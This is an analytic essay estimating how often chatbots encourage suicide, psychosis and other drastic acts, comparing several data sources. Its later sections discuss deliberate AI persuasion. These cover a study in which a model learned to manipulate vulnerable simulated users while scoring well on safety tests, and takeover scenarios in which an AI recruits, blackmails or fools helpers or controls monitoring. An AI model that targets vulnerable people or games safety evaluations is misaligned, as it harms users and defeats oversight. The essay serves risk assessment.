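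A 1% rise would also be hard to see in the statistics, mainly because researchers don't know exactly how many deaths to expect. If they did, 900 extra deaths would stand out, since ordinary Poisson variation on an expected 89,000 is only about 300 either way. But the age-standardised rate fell by about 1%, from 9.0 to 8.9, between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). The number of deaths rose over the same two years, from 703,000 to 727,000, so even the direction of the change depends on the measure.

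Much of the world's suicide data is also modelled. WHO has good death registration data for only 86 of 183 member states, and the other 97 account for about 61% of suicides. Some countries treat suicidal behaviour as a crime, and officials may record a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent. The latest global estimates are for 2021, so they can't reflect any effect of ChatGPT, which was released in 2022.

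National figures from countries with good death registration could eventually rule out the largest effects. If five-eighths of the acts in the high version were suicides, as in the clear cases, there would be about 3,750 extra deaths a year per billion users. That would raise the suicide rate by roughly 4% among users, and by perhaps 2% in a country where half the population uses chatbots. In the middle version, the rise among users is about 0.13%, or 110 deaths a year per billion, which is probably too small to detect in national statistics. A better study would link a company's list of users to death records and compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little, ideally following both groups from before they started.

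The background rate of psychosis is even less certain. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7. At that rate, 266,000 of a billion users would develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. For a billion users, the interval is almost 100,000 people a year wide, and it reflects only the uncertainty in the average of studies whose results varied widely.

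Much of the disagreement over psychosis rates comes from how researchers find cases. *Are We Underestimating the Incidence of Psychotic Disorder?* (Anderson, Norman and colleagues, 2018) gives two figures for non-affective psychosis in Ontario, a category that excludes psychosis accompanying mania or depression. Health records for the whole population show 55.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while early treatment programmes see only 12 or 13. When counts from one province differ by a factor of four, researchers can't expect to find a small chatbot effect by comparing totals.

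The background rate does help in judging other estimates. Alexander's loose rate of one in 8,100 equals 46% of all new psychotic disorders expected in a year. Chatbots can't plausibly be causing nearly half of all new psychosis without psychiatrists noticing. This implies that most of those 77 people were already ill, would have become ill anyway, or were not really psychotic, as his own sorting of the descriptions suggests. His strict rate of one in 100,000 is about 4% of the background rate, which is much more believable but still large enough to need better evidence than six second-hand stories.

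OpenAI found that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Only about 4,100 people in a group of 800 million would develop a first psychotic disorder in any given week, so nearly all of the 560,000 must have had an existing illness, a passing episode or no illness at all.

### Deaths that chatbots may prevent

The rates above are for acts that chatbots encouraged, not for chatbots' overall effect on deaths, because public cases can only show harm. Someone who tells a chatbot about a plan and then decides against it doesn't appear in any lawsuit.

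The evidence of benefit is thin. The Danish researchers who searched psychiatric records also found patients using chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, according to Neuroscience News. Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, still wants rigorous clinical trials before anyone uses chatbots as therapy. In Mental Health UK's poll, a fifth of those who used chatbots for their mental health thought one had helped them avoid a crisis, but neither the poll nor the Danish study measured deaths prevented.

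In the middle version, chatbots cause about 110 suicides a year per billion users. To offset those, they would have to prevent one in 800 of the 89,000 suicides that would otherwise happen. That seems quite possible for a service that sends people to crisis lines every day and that more than a million users a week talk to about suicide. But it is equally possible that a kind, always available chatbot keeps some people from calling a friend or a doctor who would have done more for them. If those people killed themselves, their chats would contain no message encouraging suicide that a lawyer could quote.

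Even if chatbots helped more people than they harmed, that would not excuse the harmful replies. The benefits and harms fall on different people, and a company can remove the harmful encouragement without removing the comfort chatbots provide. The balance matters mainly for working out whether chatbots have raised or lowered the suicide rate, which can't be determined from the public cases.

### A smaller group at higher risk

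An average over a billion users hides how concentrated the risk may be. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment, which is 1.5 million people in the round-number example. If all 50 known cases came from this group, the group's rate would be about 1 in 30,000, or 667 times the rate for all users.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

1. Every case came from the attached group. At least one probably didn't, since the woman with epilepsy showed no sign of attachment. In the Human Line Project's reports, companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but only 20% of reports gave it.
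2. The same people stay attached all year. If a different 0.15% became attached every week, the group would grow to 78 million over the year, and the rate per person would fall to about 1 in 1.6 million.
3. OpenAI's detector picks out the right people. If half of those it flags are false alarms, the real group is half as large and its rate is 1 in 15,000.
4. The share is the same for every chatbot. It must be higher for companion apps, which people install in order to have a relationship.
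5. The 50 known cases are all the cases. With an under-reporting factor of 100, the rate would be 1 in 300.

The last figure shows the problem with combining the most alarming choice at each step. The eight clear cases and two billion user-years give an unadjusted rate of 1 in 375,000 in the attached group.

The background rate has to cover the same group as the denominator. At the ordinary suicide rate, about 130 of 1.5 million people would die by suicide each year, and the rate is probably higher among people who are attached to a chatbot at the expense of their other relationships. Fifty known cases in this group would therefore not prove an excess. But the narrower rate is more useful to a company deciding where to put its safeguards, and to anyone who wants to know how a particular lonely and troubled person might respond.

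### What each rate counts

Different kinds of evidence give figures ranging from three in four to one in hundreds of millions. Each figure counts a different event among different people, so they are not competing estimates of one quantity.

| Evidence | Event counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice experiment | Participant who discussed a personal problem says they followed a chatbot's mostly ordinary advice | 3 in 4 participants |
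| Human Line Project, first-hand reports | User who reported harm describes the chatbot encouraging harm | 1 in 5 reports |
| OpenAI, suicide | User shows explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 1 in 670 users in a week |
| OpenAI, psychosis or mania | User shows possible signs, whatever the chatbot said | 1 in 1,400 users in a week |
| Danish hospital records | Staff recorded chatbot use with apparent harm to the patient | 1 in 1,400 psychiatric patients over almost three years |
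| Anthropic, beliefs | User seems to have adopted a false belief | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Anthropic, actions | User seems to have acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 conversations |
| Tennessee hospital records | Chatbot use seems to have worsened psychosis | 1 in 7,700 mental health patients over more than three years |
| Alexander's reader survey | Someone noticed signs of AI psychosis in a person close to them | 1 in 8,100 people a year |
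| Public cases, middle estimate | User carried out a drastic act that a chatbot encouraged or proposed | 1 in 1.7 million user-years |
| Public cases, middle estimate with causal share | The same, and the user would not otherwise have acted | 1 in 5.6 million user-years |
| Clear public cases, unadjusted | The same as the middle estimate, and the case became public with fairly clear evidence | 1 in 250 million user-years |

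The Tennessee figure also mixes different products. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the hospital study, identified only 53.6% of the affected patients by the word "ChatGPT". Dividing its 28 cases by the number of the hospital's patients who used ChatGPT therefore wouldn't give a valid rate, even if that number were known.

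Anthropic's rates look high compared with the public cases partly because Sharma and colleagues mostly counted changed beliefs and regretted messages, which would not appear in court records or news reports.

The gap between OpenAI's suicide figure and the estimate from public cases is also smaller than it looks. In a billion users, 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. For the same number of users, the middle estimate implies about 375 suicides a year that a chatbot had encouraged. That would be one in 4,000 of the 1.5 million if the same people showed these signs every week, and a smaller share if some of the people changed from week to week.

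## What a low rate says about deliberate persuasion

All of these rates come from undirected conversations. People who write about AI risk worry more about directed persuasion and about chatbots that might pursue their own goals. Nobody has measured how often directed persuasion leads to drastic action, so any estimate has to be inferred mostly from other figures.

### Why the rate looks reassuring

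If a few well-chosen sentences could make an ordinary person do something terrible, chatbots should have produced them by chance by now. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300 Claude conversations. If other chatbots resemble Claude, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 such conversations a day. Yet the middle estimate is only about 1,200 cases of consequential compliance in two billion user-years, even though the most popular chatbot was sycophantic for much of that time.

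The known cases also give little reason to think that deliberate manipulation would work. In six of the eight clear cases, the user was already heading toward the act. Chail, for example, bought a crossbow before he had the app. Anyone trying to predict who would act would also almost always be wrong, and would know even less about when. Even among people who show signs of suicidal planning, the middle estimate is that at most about one in 4,000 a year dies by suicide after a chatbot's encouragement.

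*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that AI psychosis "has affected very few people as far as anyone knows". It quotes Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that troubling cases are rare and typically involve people who talk to chatbots for hours on end, often instead of sleeping.

The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* considers what a vastly more intelligent machine could achieve with words. It starts with the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself ("Words don't work that way"). The post then ranks persuasive power in levels, from worse than a good salesman to complete control of someone's body. It expresses doubt that the higher levels are possible, partly because human behaviour may be as hard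 to predict as the weather. It also argues that a car dealer can sell to someone who wants a car but would find it close to impossible to sell to someone who doesn't.

That fits the cases fairly well, but Caplan's ten words are easy to dismiss, whereas Chail and his Replika companion exchanged more than 5,000 messages. The post also does not call AI persuasion harmless. Its writer would not be surprised by an AI that was as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and tailored its message to each of a great many people, but would be surprised by anything more persuasive than that.

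### The chatbots were not trying

If few users take drastic action after talking to chatbots that weren't deliberately trying to persuade them, that is little evidence of how many would do so if a chatbot tried. Similarly, few people send their savings to a stranger by accident, but that is a poor guide to how many a fraudster could talk into it.

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this point by saying that ChatGPT doesn't try to get a hedge fund manager under its influence to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, likewise describes today's agreeable chatbots as an "unconscious attacker". He expects systems to increasingly predict whom a message will work on, when, and why.

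Developers had also trained the chatbots, imperfectly, to discourage harm. A persuader could leave out that training or reverse it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) calls persuasive ability "fundamentally dual-use", because a model told to mislead can use the same skill to make false arguments. But it cites evidence that people are not gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

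Until we know how often chatbots urge people to take drastic action, we can't infer from the low overall rate how people would respond to a chatbot that urged everyone. The overall rate is how often chatbots urge such acts multiplied by how often people then comply. If chatbots urge one user in 100,000 each year, the middle estimate of 1 in 1.7 million means that about one in 17 of those users complied, which would be alarming. If they urge one user in 1,000, only about one in 1,700 complied, which would be fairly reassuring. A company could narrow down the compliance rate by counting how often its chatbot encourages drastic acts.

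### Choosing whom to persuade

Chatbots also didn't choose their listeners, but a persuader could look for the people most likely to act. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to do this without anyone asking it to. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. A minority approved of encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly.

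The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests.

The task was easier than it would be with real people, because the vulnerable users' background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The users were also programs, so the experiment shows that a model can sort people by their likely approval, but it doesn't show that the people it picks would act. Real conversations do contain useful signs, though. Sharma and colleagues found that indications of vulnerability, attachment and dependence mostly went with higher rates of actualized distortion.

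Better selection lets a persuader reach the people who would act while talking to fewer people who would refuse and might complain, but it doesn't increase the number who would act. If everyone susceptible were in a group that made up one in 300 users, a persuader could ignore more than 99% of a billion users but would still have to approach over three million.

### Multiplying by a billion

Among a billion users, a rate of 1 in 10 million a year would mean that 100 people take drastic action at a chatbot's urging each year. A rate of 1 in a million would mean 1,000 people, and 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000. The middle estimate is about 600 people a year, or 180 counting only those who would not have acted without the chatbot.

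Some AI-risk arguments depend on the actions of very few people. In a well-known scenario of Yudkowsky's, quoted in the forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an AI needs "at least one human" it can pay, blackmail or fool. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that cultivates a group of human helpers and puts more effort into those who make progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasons similarly about people who might use AI to build biological weapons. He writes that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once", and sees a serious risk when it is added up across millions of people and several years.

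The multiplication is correct, but those 600 people would be scattered around the world rather than working as a team, and most of them would be harming themselves. For example, one stops taking epilepsy tablets in Seattle, and another walks into the grounds of a castle. An AI pursuing a particular goal would have little use for most of them. The number it could use is the total multiplied by the share who would do the particular act it needed, the share of those who would do it competently, and the share of those who would do it on time.

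Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% would do the act in question, 20% of those would do it competently, and 10% of those would do it in the month when it was needed. That leaves one person in 500. If people act independently, the chance of getting at least one such person is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of such people.

| Rate per year | People who act, among a billion users | Expected number who are useful | Chance of at least one |
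|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 20 | Nearly 100% |

The number of people depends heavily on what the AI wants them to do. If it only wanted them to send it their savings, almost everyone it persuaded could do so in time, and the middle row would give about 100 people instead of two. If it needed an employee of one particular laboratory, and one user in 100,000 worked there, the middle row would give 0.01 people a year before any allowance for competence or timing. Having a billion users wouldn't help the AI in that case, because it would have to persuade someone in that laboratory, and a rate for random users is very little evidence of whether it could.

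*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also makes this second kind of argument when it names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets. Cases of AI psychosis offer some support for the first kind, which requires only that a few people somewhere will do roughly what the AI wants. They offer almost none for the second, because it depends on persuading a chosen person who may have no inclination to comply.

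### How closely can a chatbot steer someone?

The record favours the sceptics on competence. Chail surrendered, and Gavalas's alleged attack near Miami airport killed no one. Amodei concedes that disturbed people are unpredictable and that most may lack the patience for a process lasting months, but he calls this "very flimsy protection" because determined terrorists don't share those failings. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects an AI would need people such as engineers and security experts, but notes that most of the people they have seen fall in love with a chatbot are older and don't fit that description. This is only one person's impression, but it addresses the relevant question of whether the people chatbots influence have the skills an AI would need.

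But some people have followed a chatbot's instructions closely. Torres did when he changed his drugs, and Bowen Wan's parents say she did too. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more in which users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and appeared to send them as written. Some other users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Most of these acts were small, but they show that a chatbot can sometimes control what a person does and when.

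A persuader also doesn't need to predict in advance who will act. It could ask many people for something trivial, see who does it, and ask those people for more. In the petition experiments, a strategy based on gradually increasing commitment raised signing by 20.6 percentage points, one of the larger increases. It is unknown whether such steps could lead as far as a drastic act.

The more people a persuader approaches, the more likely someone is to notice. In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the writer's friend raises this objection, arguing that humans adapt to new tricks and push back, unlike software that an attacker can exploit without warning. The writer replies that dictators have taken power anyway. That supports the possibility of mass persuasion, but it doesn't show that an AI could recruit thousands of people through a company's own chat service without being caught. The company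 holds the logs, and families have already found incriminating messages on phones. These safeguards would be much weaker if the company itself were behind the persuasion or the AI controlled the company's monitoring.

### Do the petition experiments close the gap?

The petition experiments show that giving a chatbot a goal can change what people do. But we can't use them to estimate how much such a goal would raise the rate of drastic action, because signing a petition takes little effort and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised.

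Many people already sympathise with a petition about child poverty. Far fewer are inclined towards the dangerous acts an AI might need done, so a persuader that mainly mobilises the willing would soon run out of people to recruit. The experiments are therefore most relevant to things people already half intend to do. That is still worrying, because many people think about suicide or stopping their medication and never act on it.

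In one respect, a popular chatbot has an easier task than the experimenters did. The eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. That obstacle is largely gone when someone already uses a chatbot every day, although a user who wanted help with a spreadsheet might not want to discuss nuclear disarmament.

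Other experiments give reason not to generalize far from any single rate. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting such tactics in chat logs would be a poor way to estimate how many people will act.

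Researchers who doubt AI's power to persuade mostly write about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing behaviour than to transform it, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* says AI's effect on elections will probably stay limited because deeply held political views are hard to shift. An article from Bocconi University says the finding that small models can match humans in single-message persuasion may point to a ceiling on how persuasive AI can be, though it notes that nobody had tuned the messages to persuade.

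AI now appears able to persuade better than even expert humans, at least in text conversations about policy. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders, none of their 318 estimates of individual human performance exceeded the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. The study measured opinions rather than actions, though, and the effect mostly faded.

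The sceptics may still be right about elections. A campaign has to persuade a large share of voters and keep them persuaded until polling day, whereas an AI looking for a few helpers could succeed even if nearly everyone refused. Studies of the average voter can't show how the most responsive one in a million would behave.

### A human limit or a property of the model?

If a fixed human resistance explained the low rate, changing the chatbot should have little effect on that rate. Chatbots' replies do change. The If Anyone Builds It essay reports that within days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI replaced a hidden instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid flattery. It also quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Models differed greatly in the replayed delusional conversations.

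It is less clear that users' behaviour changed with the amount of encouragement, because publicity and reporting delays could explain much of the cluster of cases in 2025. The changes that year show that the amount of encouragement depends on the model, and they make it likely that the number of drastic acts does too. There may still be a human limit to how people respond to a given amount of encouragement, but the events of 2025 don't show where it is.

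AI-risk writers disagree about how much the cases prove. The If Anyone Builds It essay calls them only "a small amount of evidence" on how easily AI could manipulate healthy people. It gives more weight to the fact that the chatbots kept feeding delusions for months while their developers tried to stop them. Amodei goes much further and suggests that far more powerful models, in touch with people for months or years, could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into a desired ideology. A rate of one in millions neither supports nor refutes his claim, because it comes from much weaker models that had no such goal.

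*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum post, rejects the comparison of such an AI to a salesman. It argues that people would usually benefit from trusting the AI, so the question is whether they would notice when something was wrong. Such an AI would seldom need to urge anyone to take drastic action. It could recommend a supplier or advise a manager to approve a plan. The advice trial, in which most participants said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, is a better guide to requests like these than the rate of drastic action.
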